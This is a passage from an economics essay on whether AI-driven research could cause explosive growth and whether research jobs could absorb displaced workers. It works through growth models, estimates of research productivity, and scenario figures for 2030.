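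AI would not have to do all the research. The figures in the middle column shrink in proportion to the share of research that AI does, so with m at 80 percent AI would need to do a little more than 57 percent of it. The condition comes from Aghion and colleagues, whose original proof contained an error. Charles Jones (2026) reports in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that the economist Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected that a neater proof existed, and the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced one in December 2025.

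These thresholds hold only if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, a single essential task that only people can do prevents the explosion, so the case for an explosion after partial automation is only as strong as the case against such weak links.

### Faster growth that stays steady

Restrepo lets machines take over every essential task in production as well as in research, and still finds no explosion. He assumes that the economy's stock of compute grows at a constant rate. His parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find and corresponds to 1−φ, with λ equal to 1. In the long run,

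growth rate of ideas = growth rate of compute / β

growth rate of output = growth rate of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The first line is the semi-endogenous growth formula with compute in the place of people. The second adds the compute that works in production. Take compute growing by 30 percent a year, which is close to its average from 1980 to 2007, when the world's computing capacity rose about a thousandfold. With β at 2.86, ideas grow by 30/2.86 = 10.5 percent a year. Output grows by 40.5 percent a year, 30 points of which come from the extra compute in production and 10.5 from ideas that make all compute more productive. (The formulas compound growth continuously.)

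The stock of ideas then grows 30 times as fast as it would if people did the research and the population grew by 1 percent a year. It would double about every seven years, even if the population were shrinking, because growth no longer depends on the number of people.

Yet the growth rate stays at 40.5 percent forever. This is explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which covers any year in which world output ends up more than 30 percent above its previous peak. It is not explosive in the sense of a growth rate that keeps rising. The distinction would matter little to a displaced worker, who would face an economy that grows more than ten times as fast as today's and runs its research on compute.

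Restrepo also calculates the share of compute that should go to research to make people as well off as possible over time. For the same example, with a discount rate of 1 percent a year and logarithmic utility, his formula gives about 25 percent. Research now takes 3.5 percent of American GDP. An economy could thus devote a far larger share of its resources to research than it does today and spend nearly all of that share on machines.

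### Research sectors that speed each other up

Both of these models treat ideas as a single stock. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into linked sectors instead. Two feedback loops connect them:

- In the technological loop, a discovery or a newly automated task in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Better AI software, for instance, could help to design better chips, and better chips run more AI software.
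- In the economic loop, discoveries raise output, and the economy spends part of the extra output on more research.

Diminishing returns work against both loops, because ideas get harder to find in every sector. Growth becomes explosive only when the combined strength of the two loops outweighs the diminishing returns. Automation strengthens the loops because a better chip or a bigger budget can greatly increase the number of researchers when machines do the research, but can't do much to increase it when only people do.

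A simplified example with invented numbers shows how links between sectors can make gains grow when they would otherwise die out. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 percent in software and 0.3 percent in everything else, while a 1 percent improvement in everything else leads to a further 0.5 percent there and 0.5 percent in software. If neither sector affected the other, improvements in both would die out, because 0.8 and 0.5 are below 1. But because they do, a 1 percent improvement in both leads to gains of 1.3 percent in software and 0.8 percent in everything else in the next round, then 1.44 and 0.79 percent, then 1.55 and 0.83 percent, and the gains keep growing from there.

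In this two-sector case, growth explodes if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which each sector's effect on itself falls short of 1. Here the first product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so two sectors that could not sustain growth alone can do it together. If either sector's effect on itself were above 1, that sector's growth would explode without the other.

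Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress. When AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that human bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

This result differs sharply from Trammell and Korinek's, even though Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, and much of the difference comes from software. Trammell and Korinek's main calculation uses one γ of about a third for the whole economy, but they add that research effort seems to have much higher returns in software and chips, where estimates of γ are above 1. An economy-wide average hides sectors like these, while a model with several sectors can let them drive growth.

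The simulation also supports this view's claim about progress better than its claim that people will disappear from research. Outside software, people would still be doing some 95 percent of the research when growth took off. Research in medicine or materials might then be short of people and able to pay them well, at least until AI learned to do that work too.

### What makes compute grow

Restrepo, like Davidson and colleagues, assumes that AI can do research and that ideas get harder to find. They reach different conclusions because they differ on where compute comes from and how much it can do.

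In Restrepo's model, the total stock of compute grows at a rate that nothing in the economy can change. Discoveries make the economy richer, but the extra wealth doesn't make compute grow faster. He also assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually settles at a fixed value, so AI software stops getting more efficient. Davidson and colleagues' simulation relies more on gains in software efficiency than on any other improvement. In their model, research improves the technology used for research, and higher output pays for more research.

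His result depends heavily on the first assumption. In his model, output is proportional to ideas multiplied by compute. If people put a fixed share of output into new compute, the growth rate of compute would be proportional to the stock of ideas. As ideas accumulated, compute would grow faster, which would make ideas grow faster too. Growth would explode no matter how large β was.

The supply of compute may respond to ideas only in part, for example because chip factories are slow to build. The table is based on Restrepo's example, but each 1 percent of extra ideas also raises the stock of compute by some percentage, on top of the 30 percent a year that it grows regardless of ideas.

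| Extra compute from 1% more ideas | Growth of compute per year | Growth of ideas per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (Restrepo's assumption) | 30% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 46% | 16% |
| 2% | 100% | 35% |
| 2.86% or more | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Steady growth survives a moderate response and ends when the response is as strong as the diminishing returns that β measures.

Restrepo's assumption has some historical support, since computing capacity grew at a fairly regular pace for decades. But the stock of Nvidia chips has lately doubled every ten months as investment in AI surged. Nvidia's chips are only part of all compute, and rapid growth from a small base can't last forever. Still, this growth suggests that the supply of compute responds to money, as it does in the economic loop. Restrepo would reply that an explosion requires explosive growth in compute, which someone has to build.

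### Chips, energy and experiments

The most serious objection to an explosion is that building things takes time. In the example with φ at 0.5, the first doubling of ideas takes ten years, the tenth takes about five months, and the twentieth takes five days, which is too short to build a chip factory or finish a drug trial. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That makes a true singularity harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential without one.

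Even with slower loops, though, economic growth might still accelerate dramatically. Erdil and Besiroglu test this with a model in which there are no new ideas and the economy just builds more digital workers. They estimate that the hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If such a system does as much as an average American worker, an economy that invests at least 20 percent of its output grows by more than 30 percent a year. The result changes little if investments take a few years to pay off.

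The cost estimate is much less certain than the logic. If matching a worker took ten times as much hardware, the formula would require the economy to invest all of its output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same review, notes that the cost of robots is unclear and that a rush for chips could push up their price, although better technology would probably bring it down substantially. It also describes a milder possibility, in which AI takes over most tasks in less than ten years and causes a short surge in growth, even though people remain essential for the rest.

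Energy is a harder problem because even a superintelligent AI can't change the laws of physics. Aghion and colleagues observe that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are approaching thermodynamic limits. If energy is essential and hard to improve, it could hold back everything else, including the AI.

Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the earth's surface as people use. If the resource share stayed at 5 percent, machines could do up to 95 percent of production, far above the 65 percent in the table at which growth starts to explode. But the share might rise as everything else became plentiful. Growth could then eventually slow, even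 with production and research fully automated, but only after a long period of acceleration.

Research may run short of information too. Trammell and Korinek suggest that researchers learn much of what they need from everyday economic activity, such as how a product fails in use. Even ten million brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for more evidence, and research would grow only as fast as output. Automating research alone would again not be enough.

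Such shortages would create research jobs only where people do the scarce work, as they may in experiments. But Restrepo argues that machines will eventually control laboratory equipment too, using some compute and energy.

### Would AI face the same pond?

Even tireless researchers may find fewer good ideas over time. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. If the best ideas have already been found, φ stays low whether people or AI do the research. The same would apply to ideas for improving AI.

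Some of the reasons ideas are getting harder to find may apply only to people, however. Human researchers spend years learning what others already know, and an AI that could draw on far more of that knowledge at once would avoid much of this burden. Trammell and Korinek add that people can share thoughts only slowly, while a bigger computer can work as one system, so adding compute might lead to less duplicated work than adding researchers. Researchers' average ability has also fallen as more people have entered research, whereas AI developers could copy their best system. Correcting for this decline raises an estimate of γ from about a third to three-fifths, which is still too low for growth to explode through research alone. But at that value, growth would explode once machines did 40 percent of production, which is about the share of income that capital earns now.

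Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more sceptical. They build three models in which AI makes researchers more productive, increases the effective scale of research or makes it easier to build on earlier ideas. In simulations based on American data, AI alone may not be able to speed up the growth of ideas indefinitely. Explosive growth requires unusual parameter combinations, and any burst of rapid growth is short. But they set artificial general intelligence aside as science fiction, so they study AI that helps researchers rather than replaces them. Their results are evidence against an explosion from today's kind of AI assistance, but much weaker evidence against Restrepo or Davidson and colleagues, who start from machines that can do the work alone.

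Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and a preference for goods made by people, and find none of them decisive. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before the end of this century at about even. They caution against putting much confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models to conditions nobody has observed. Governments could slow the process, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would usually take lasting cooperation between countries that each have strong reasons to go ahead.

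## The view that few displaced workers could become researchers

Some people doubt that research could absorb more than a small part of a displaced workforce, whether AI ends up helping researchers or replacing them. They argue that research employs very few people and that those who are best at it tend to work in it already.

### How few people do research

Researchers are hard to count because many scientists and engineers mainly do other work. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use a survey of college graduates that the US National Science Foundation has run since the 1990s. They count graduates as researchers if they work in science, engineering or a related occupation and report research or development as their main activity. They use census data to extend the estimates back to 1960. By this measure, researchers rose from 0.6 percent of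 the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017.

Other definitions give larger numbers. Dividing the research payroll by the average wage gives 35 in every 1,000 workers, partly because researchers earn more than the average worker. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, count everyone in computing, mathematical and scientific occupations, since a software engineer who makes a firm more efficient is innovating too. This gives roughly 50 to 60 in every 1,000 workers.

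If 3 percent of the workforce moved into research, research staff would roughly triple on the narrow count, from 14 to 44 in every 1,000 workers, and grow by about half on the broad count. Either would be an enormous expansion for research, but it would employ only 30 more of every 1,000 workers. At the average wage, the new staff would cost about 1.8 percent of GDP, on top of a research budget of 3.5 percent, before any spending on equipment.

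The gain in ideas would be worthwhile but slow. With γ at 0.35, doubling research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 27 percent, because 2^0.35 is 1.27. If ideas would otherwise grow by 1.67 percent a year, as Korinek and colleagues assume, the stock would be about 7 percent higher after five years than without the doubling, 12 percent higher after ten and 20 percent higher after 25. The full gain equals about 15 years of ordinary growth. These figures assume that the newcomers are as good at research as existing researchers.

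### Whether newcomers would be as good

Ekerdt and Wu doubt that assumption. If the people best suited to research are already in it, an expanding research sector has to recruit less suited people, so the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research they can do.

Nobody can observe research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, each person has a general ability that raises earnings in any graduate job, a second ability specific to research, and a third specific to other graduate work. People go to college if their general ability makes it worthwhile, and graduates then choose between research and other jobs. Ekerdt and Wu look for the mix of abilities that best reproduces people's actual earnings and choices.

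This view rests mainly on two patterns in earnings data. First, earnings became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as we would expect if colleges expanded by admitting weaker students. Second, graduates who left research between 2010 and 2015 had earned about 8 percent less than the researchers who stayed, while graduates who left other jobs for research had earned about 20 percent more than the colleagues they left. People who switch are probably those for whom the choice was close, so the researchers nearest to leaving seem to be weaker than the average researcher.

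Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that researchers' average ability fell 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. Repeating the estimate on 1,000 resampled datasets changes it by only a few percentage points. The 2024 version of their paper, which used data up to 2017, estimated a fall of 49 percent.

Combined with the head count, the older estimate implies that the extra researchers may have added little. The share of the labour force in research grew by a factor of 2.3 while average ability roughly halved, so research input per worker in the economy rose by only about 19 percent. On these figures, each additional researcher contributed about a seventh as much as the average researcher of 1960, or a little over a quarter as much as the average researcher of 2017.

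If the next recruits were no worse than that, doubling the research staff would raise research input by about 28 percent. With γ at about 0.6, its value after correcting for the fall in ability, the stock of ideas would eventually rise by 16 percent, compared with 52 percent if the newcomers were as able as today's researchers. The correction therefore raises the estimated value of good researchers but lowers that of additional recruits.

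Other evidence points the same way. In two American surveys that followed young people from 1979 and 1997, scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied aptitude test scores, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations per year of patenting early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year and field. Ekerdt and Wu caution that later inventors may have had less experience or more to learn before they could contribute. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a planned expansion of doctoral places.

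The estimate assumes that the entire rise in earnings inequality among graduates comes from selection, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If something else made graduate pay more unequal, the estimate is off, though they argue it could be too high or too low. As a check, they compare their model with earlier work on college graduates in general. Their model implies that the pay advantage of a degree would have been about 32 percent larger if graduates' average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000. An earlier study put the figure at about 30 percent.

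The same results, however, are much less discouraging for displaced graduates. Nearly all of the estimated fall in ability comes from college expansion rather than from graduates' choices between research and other jobs. In the 2024 estimates, graduates who are good at research also tend to be good at other graduate work (the correlation is 0.96), so moving more of them into research would lower researchers' average ability only slightly. AI threatens office and professional jobs first, and many people in those jobs have degrees. The selection argument therefore applies much more to a displaced warehouse worker than to a displaced accountant.

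But the model makes it too easy for an accountant to become a researcher. It lets graduates switch to research without learning chemistry or spending years on a doctorate, and it uses their earnings in one kind of work to measure their talent at another. It estimates who could have become a researcher by choosing differently at 20, which may be a poor guide to who could do so at 45.

Even able newcomers might add less as research grows. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who must either discover something or catch up with what others have discovered. In a larger community, knowledge advances faster, so everyone spends more time catching up, and each additional researcher speeds up progress by less. In this model, the number of people at the front of the field is roughly the square root of the size of the whole community. Doubling a community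 of 10,000 would raise the number at the front from about 100 to about 141.

### Research jobs that yield few ideas

A displaced worker could find a job in research and still add little to the stock of ideas. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established firms sometimes hire researchers mainly to keep them away from competitors. If a firm earns good profits from its product and fears that a start-up will replace it, it can hire many of the researchers that start-ups need, bidding up their pay until some start-ups can't afford to begin. The firm can profit from this even if its own researchers discover very little.

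The tactic works only if researchers are scarce and higher pay attracts few new ones. To test this, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues link American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 with the stock market's valuation of the inventions. When patents in a field become 1 percent more valuable, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rises by only 0.14 percent. The response has weakened from 0.17 percent before 1996 to 0.07 percent since.

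They also find that industries where established firms spend more on research have fewer new firms, longer-lived established firms and slower productivity growth. All three patterns are stronger where the supply of researchers responds least to rewards. These are correlations, and the same patterns might appear in an industry that is running out of ideas, even if its firms had no defensive motive. Their evidence that researchers are scarce is stronger than their evidence about why firms hire them.

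Research would absorb far fewer displaced workers if few of them could become researchers. If machines took over half of labour's share in production and everybody could do either job, research employment would rise from 35 to 68 in every 1,000 workers. If the number of researchers instead responded to pay as weakly as inventors respond to the value of patents, it would rise only to about 38. Most of the extra research money would go into higher pay for existing researchers, who would end up earning about 1.8 times as much as production workers. The comparison with inventors is rough, because it draws on how they choose between fields, not on whether people in other occupations become inventors, and people may adjust more over a whole career.

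If displaced workers could do research, defensive hiring would be less effective, because a firm can't keep its rivals from hiring researchers when thousands of capable people are looking for work. So the evidence for defensive hiring is also evidence that, until now, few outsiders have been able to take these jobs.

### What the models assume about moving

Growth models differ greatly in their assumptions about who can move into research, and these assumptions largely determine how many displaced workers research can absorb. In the simplest models anyone can switch, whereas Restrepo assumes that scientists have distinct skills. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh fix the number of knowledge workers, so a worker who loses a job elsewhere can't become one at any wage.

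GATE, a 2025 simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes two extreme cases. In the first, displaced workers all move to the tasks that people still do, and in the second, they stop working permanently. The first case gives research its best chance of absorbing displaced workers, provided that some of those tasks are in research, and the second rules it out. Neither case shows how long a move takes or what happens to people while they search.

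### Where displaced workers go in the 2026 scenarios

In a paper published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues model the search for new jobs month by month until 2030. They divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group includes 62 percent of workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and scientists belong to it. The other group does work such as construction, repair and food preparation. In the model, AI can do tasks only in the cognitive group because rapid progress in robotics is left out.

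Displaced cognitive workers mostly have to look for jobs in the other group of occupations, where demand for labour grows because a richer economy needs more of everything and AI can't do the physical part of the work. With σ at 0.5, employment there rises by the growth in output per worker minus half the growth in wages. For example, if output per worker rises by 10 percent and wages by 4 percent, these occupations need about 8 percent more workers.

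Only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job in the 2010s found it outside cognitive work, and managers and professionals made this move less often than sales and office staff. In normal times, a worker's job search is 17 percent as effective outside their old type of work as within it. Korinek and colleagues expect the move to become harder when many people try it at once, so they lower this figure to 8 percent in their middle scenario and 4 percent in their extreme one. They chose these reductions by judgement because AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure the effect.

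| Situation at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
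| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Of every 1,000 people in the labour force, 14 do research. In the substantial scenario, about 23 leave cognitive jobs, and most of them find work in other occupations. In the extreme scenario, about 129 leave, only about 48 find work in other occupations, and unemployment rises by 81. To employ those 81, research would need nearly seven times its present staff.

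In this model, the research budget is a share of GDP, and losing a job elsewhere does not lead anyone into research. In the extreme scenario, the growth rate of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year by 2030, while GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent. Nearly all the extra output comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply.

The paper presents its estimate of the gain in ideas as a probable lower bound. The estimate leaves out any feedback from new ideas to better AI, which drives the explosive growth in other models, and it stops at 2030, before most of the gain from extra research would arrive. Correcting either omission would not make room in research for displaced workers.

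Whether displaced workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how fast wages fall. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would find work. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages closed a tenth of the gap each year, they would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment would reach 24 percent.

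The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Its August 2026 survey covered 10,980 American adults' expectations of AI, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. The typical respondent thought someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with about three months for an ordinary job search.

In this account, displaced workers would have to gain from AI in some way other than research. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose, so a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could restore their income and leave others better off. According to the paper, no government has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

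### Could research open up?

The best reason to think research could absorb more people is that the share of people doing it has risen for decades. The number of American researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017. In 18 rich countries for which Ekerdt and Wu have OECD data, the share of the population in research doubled between 1980 and 2010. American universities now award more than six times as many research doctorates a year as they did in 1958. Research pay stayed ahead of other graduate pay throughout this growth, so employers evidently wanted the extra people.

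The difficulty is how fast research would have to grow. Research took 57 years to increase its share of the American labour force by 8 workers per 1,000, while the substantial scenario removes 23 per 1,000 from cognitive jobs in less than four years. Research also grew more slowly than the number of graduates, and the share of American graduates who do research fell from 5.6 percent in 1960 to about 3.7 percent in 2017.

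Still, a displaced graduate might find a research job even if the total number of research jobs hardly grew, because some researchers leave. In the newer version of their study, Ekerdt and Wu find that about 20 percent of researchers moved to other work between surveys two or three years apart, and others took their places. But a displaced graduate who filled such an opening would be taking a job that someone else would have filled.

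AI could also reduce the training that research requires. A person who can't program or do statistics might run a useful study if AI handled both. Whether this opens research to many more people depends on which tasks AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), who find that automating an occupation's less expert tasks raises the expertise required for the remaining work and its pay, while automating the expert tasks lowers both. If AI does the literature searches and data cleaning that assistants used to do, research becomes harder to enter. If it does the difficult analysis and leaves people to carry out the experiments, more people could take part, but for lower pay.

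Those experiments might need many more technicians if AI produces more leads than laboratories can test. These technicians would often have no degree, so they would not appear in the usual counts of researchers. But laboratories would have to compete for them with every other employer of manual workers. In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive group is a third higher than it would be without AI. A displaced office worker who could retrain as a laboratory technician could probably also retrain as an electrician.

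## How fast ideas are getting harder to find

How much research adds to incomes depends on how much harder each new idea is to find than the last, whether people or machines do the research. If ideas quickly get harder to find, a displaced worker who becomes a researcher adds only a little to the stock of ideas, and so does an extra AI researcher. Many of the economists who disagree about whether AI will cause explosive growth accept the same idea production function and differ mostly over its exponents.

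### Measuring research productivity

Research productivity is the growth of ideas divided by research input, and both are hard to observe. Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure their effects. For a whole economy they use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. For a single product they can use a physical measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn harvest per acre.

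Spending is an awkward measure of research input because it goes up whenever researchers' pay does. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, though some of it paid for equipment.

Research across the economy might look less productive only because researchers are spread over more and more products, while progress on each product takes no more research than before. To test this, they studied individual products, crops, diseases and firms as well as the US economy as a whole, comparing a measure of progress in each with the research aimed at it.

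Research productivity fell nearly everywhere. In the American economy, research input rose about 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while productivity growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity dropped by a factor of about 41. In *The great productivity stagnation*, David Warsh quotes an estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years. Doubling the density of transistors on computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year on average.

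In medicine, the number of new drugs approved per researcher fell about 3.5 percent a year, a fivefold drop since 1970. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by comparing the years of life saved by lower death rates with the number of clinical trials and publications. In cancer, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Research productivity in a field can therefore rise for a while, even if the long-run trend is downward.

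### From falling research productivity to γ

In the idea production function with λ equal to 1, each 1 percent rise in A lowers research productivity by (1−φ) percent, which gives a way to measure the exponent:

1−φ = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of ideas

Dividing 1 by the result gives γ.

| | Growth of ideas per year | Fall in research productivity per year | 1−φ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
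| US economy | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Four crops | a little over 1% | about 5% | about 4 | about 0.25 |

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but γ is about 15 times as large for chips. This is because γ depends on how much harder ideas get to find with each 1 percent of progress, and chips improved enormously as their research productivity fell. A lasting 10 percent increase in research would eventually raise chip density by about 60 percent, but productivity in the whole economy by only about 3 percent.

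Korinek and colleagues convert the figure of 3.1 for the whole economy into the units of their model in two steps. In their model, the stock of ideas makes labour more productive, and labour earns 60 percent of income, so a 1 percent rise in the stock raises TFP by 0.6 percent. They therefore multiply 3.1 by 0.6, which gives 1.86. They also measure research input as an amount of goods instead of a number of researchers. When ideas raise wages by 1 percent, the same amount of goods pays for 1 percent fewer researchers, which adds 1 to the exponent. This gives 2.86, so γ is 1/2.86, or 0.35.

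The same evidence therefore yields four values of γ, depending on the units:

| | Research input counted in researchers | Research input counted in goods |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas measured by their effect on TFP | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Ideas measured by their effect on labour's productivity | 0.54 | 0.35 |

This matters for what displaced workers could add, because a budget fixed in goods hires fewer researchers as wages rise, while a lasting increase in the number of researchers does not shrink. Doubling the number of researchers, with their equipment, would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 45 percent, compared with 27 percent for doubling the budget in goods. The usual 0.35 is therefore a cautious figure for the research buffer, provided that newcomers are as good as existing researchers.

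Measuring research by spending or by headcount makes little difference to the historical estimate. Ekerdt and Wu count a sixfold rise in American researchers, or about 3.1 percent a year. In steady growth, 1−φ equals the growth rate of researchers divided by the growth rate of ideas. With TFP growing by about 1 percent a year, headcount also gives a 1−φ of 3.1. Correcting for researchers' falling ability changes the estimate more, raising γ to about 0.6.

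A low γ also means that ideas keep growing only because research takes up a growing share of the economy. To keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent a year in Korinek and colleagues' model, research input, counted in goods, has to grow 4.8 percent a year, while GDP grows 2 percent. Research's share of GDP must therefore rise by 2.8 percent a year, from 3.5 percent in 2024 to about 7 percent by 2049 and 14 percent by 2074. If the share stopped rising, growth in ideas would eventually slow to about 0.2 percent a year. Displaced workers could delay that slowdown by making researchers cheaper to hire.

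### Did ideas get harder to find, or did growth?

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that progress is getting harder when measured in percentage gains, as Bloom and his colleagues do, but questions why that measure should be the benchmark. Doubling the number of transistors on a modern chip adds millions of times as many transistors as doubling it did in 1971, so each researcher now adds far more of them.

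The size of the exponent suggests that the objection holds for chips but not for the economy as a whole. If each researcher kept adding the same absolute amount of progress, φ would be 0 and 1−φ would be 1. For chips, 1−φ is 0.2, which means a typical researcher adds more than before in absolute terms. It is 3.1 for the whole economy, where a typical researcher adds less to productivity than before, even in absolute terms.

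Falling research productivity does not prove stagnation, though it is often misread that way. The blog Nintil points out that the method takes progress as given and calculates how much research it required. Progress could continue at the same pace for decades while the research needed to sustain it grew. Nintil also cites a follow-up by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund (2020), who applied the method to firms in Germany and China and found falling research productivity there too.

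The most serious challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find separates finding ideas from using them to raise output. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), linked 46 years of patents to records of American firms. They found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable. The part of growth that had declined was unrelated to patenting.

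Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), report a similar finding for American manufacturing. They found that research there has become better at producing ideas that raise productivity, but that more intense technological competition makes each advance obsolete sooner.

These findings would change γ only if the drag on growth had nothing to do with research. If an outside cause, such as weaker competition, took half a percentage point off TFP growth each year, ideas would have contributed 1.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and γ would be 0.48 (1.5/3.1) instead of 0.32. But if the drag comes from rivals replacing each other's inventions faster, extra researchers would add to it, and the lower γ would still be a fair guide to what they contribute.

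Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them to protect itself in court. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a literature review, lists at least five ways to measure research productivity and finds that they do not move together. The evidence that research productivity is declining when measured by growth is strong, but the cause is less certain. Even in the more hopeful example, γ stays well below 1, so machines would still need to do much of the economy's production before growth exploded.

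### Returns to research on AI itself

AI research may be an exception to the economy's low γ. AI software includes training algorithms, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and better ways to use compute when the model runs. Once AI does all the research on this software, progress sustains itself only if the returns to that research are high enough.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. As with γ, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

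They draw on estimates by Epoch AI of how quickly software came to need less compute for the same result:

- image recognition: 1.4
- linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints: 1.1
- computer chess: 0.8
- problem-solving programs: 3.5

Software can also become more capable without getting cheaper to run, which raises the estimate of r. Limited compute for experiments lowers it, because twice as many researchers sharing the same computers can't run twice as many tests. A 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that allows for both effects is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A review by Daniel Eth and Davidson gives a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited compute.

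The table shows how much the results depend on the exact value, assuming that AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, λ is 1 and software's first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for the sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 181 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 7 months |
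| 2.0 | 8.5 months | 2 months |
| 3.6 | 7 months | 1 month |

The central estimate of r, 1.2, implies a gentle acceleration, but a value of 0.5 would mean that progress almost stopped. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 percent chance that software progress alone would accelerate. This is a judgement based on rough data, and they describe their note as rough. They also expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, so any acceleration would eventually end.

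The case for acceleration is stronger when AI improves chips as well as software. The data suggest an r of about 5 for all the inputs to chip research, close to the γ that follows from chip density. Davidson and colleagues reduce this to 3 because thinking makes up only about 60 percent of the inputs. They double it because more compute also allows more capable models, then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They put the chance of acceleration at 65 percent for chip design alone, 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent if robots also build the chip factories. These figures leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress.

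If r is 1.2, a lasting 10 percent rise in research effort would eventually improve AI software by about 12 percent, while the same rise across the economy would raise the stock of ideas by 3 or 4 percent. Displaced workers who could do AI research would add more there than almost anywhere else. But companies would also have a strong reason to use AI for that research because the returns are so high, and software research doesn't need laboratory staff.

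### How AI could slow discovery

All these estimates treat AI as more research input, or as a better substitute for it. AI might also change how easily researchers build on earlier work, and two models from 2026 describe ways this could go wrong.

In the model of Mi and colleagues, AI condenses existing knowledge and people use the condensed version to come up with new ideas. The amount of condensed knowledge that reaches a researcher equals the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI, so better AI leaves less to read. Research productivity peaks at an intermediate amount, because a researcher who gets too little has few ideas to combine and one who gets too much can't absorb it all.

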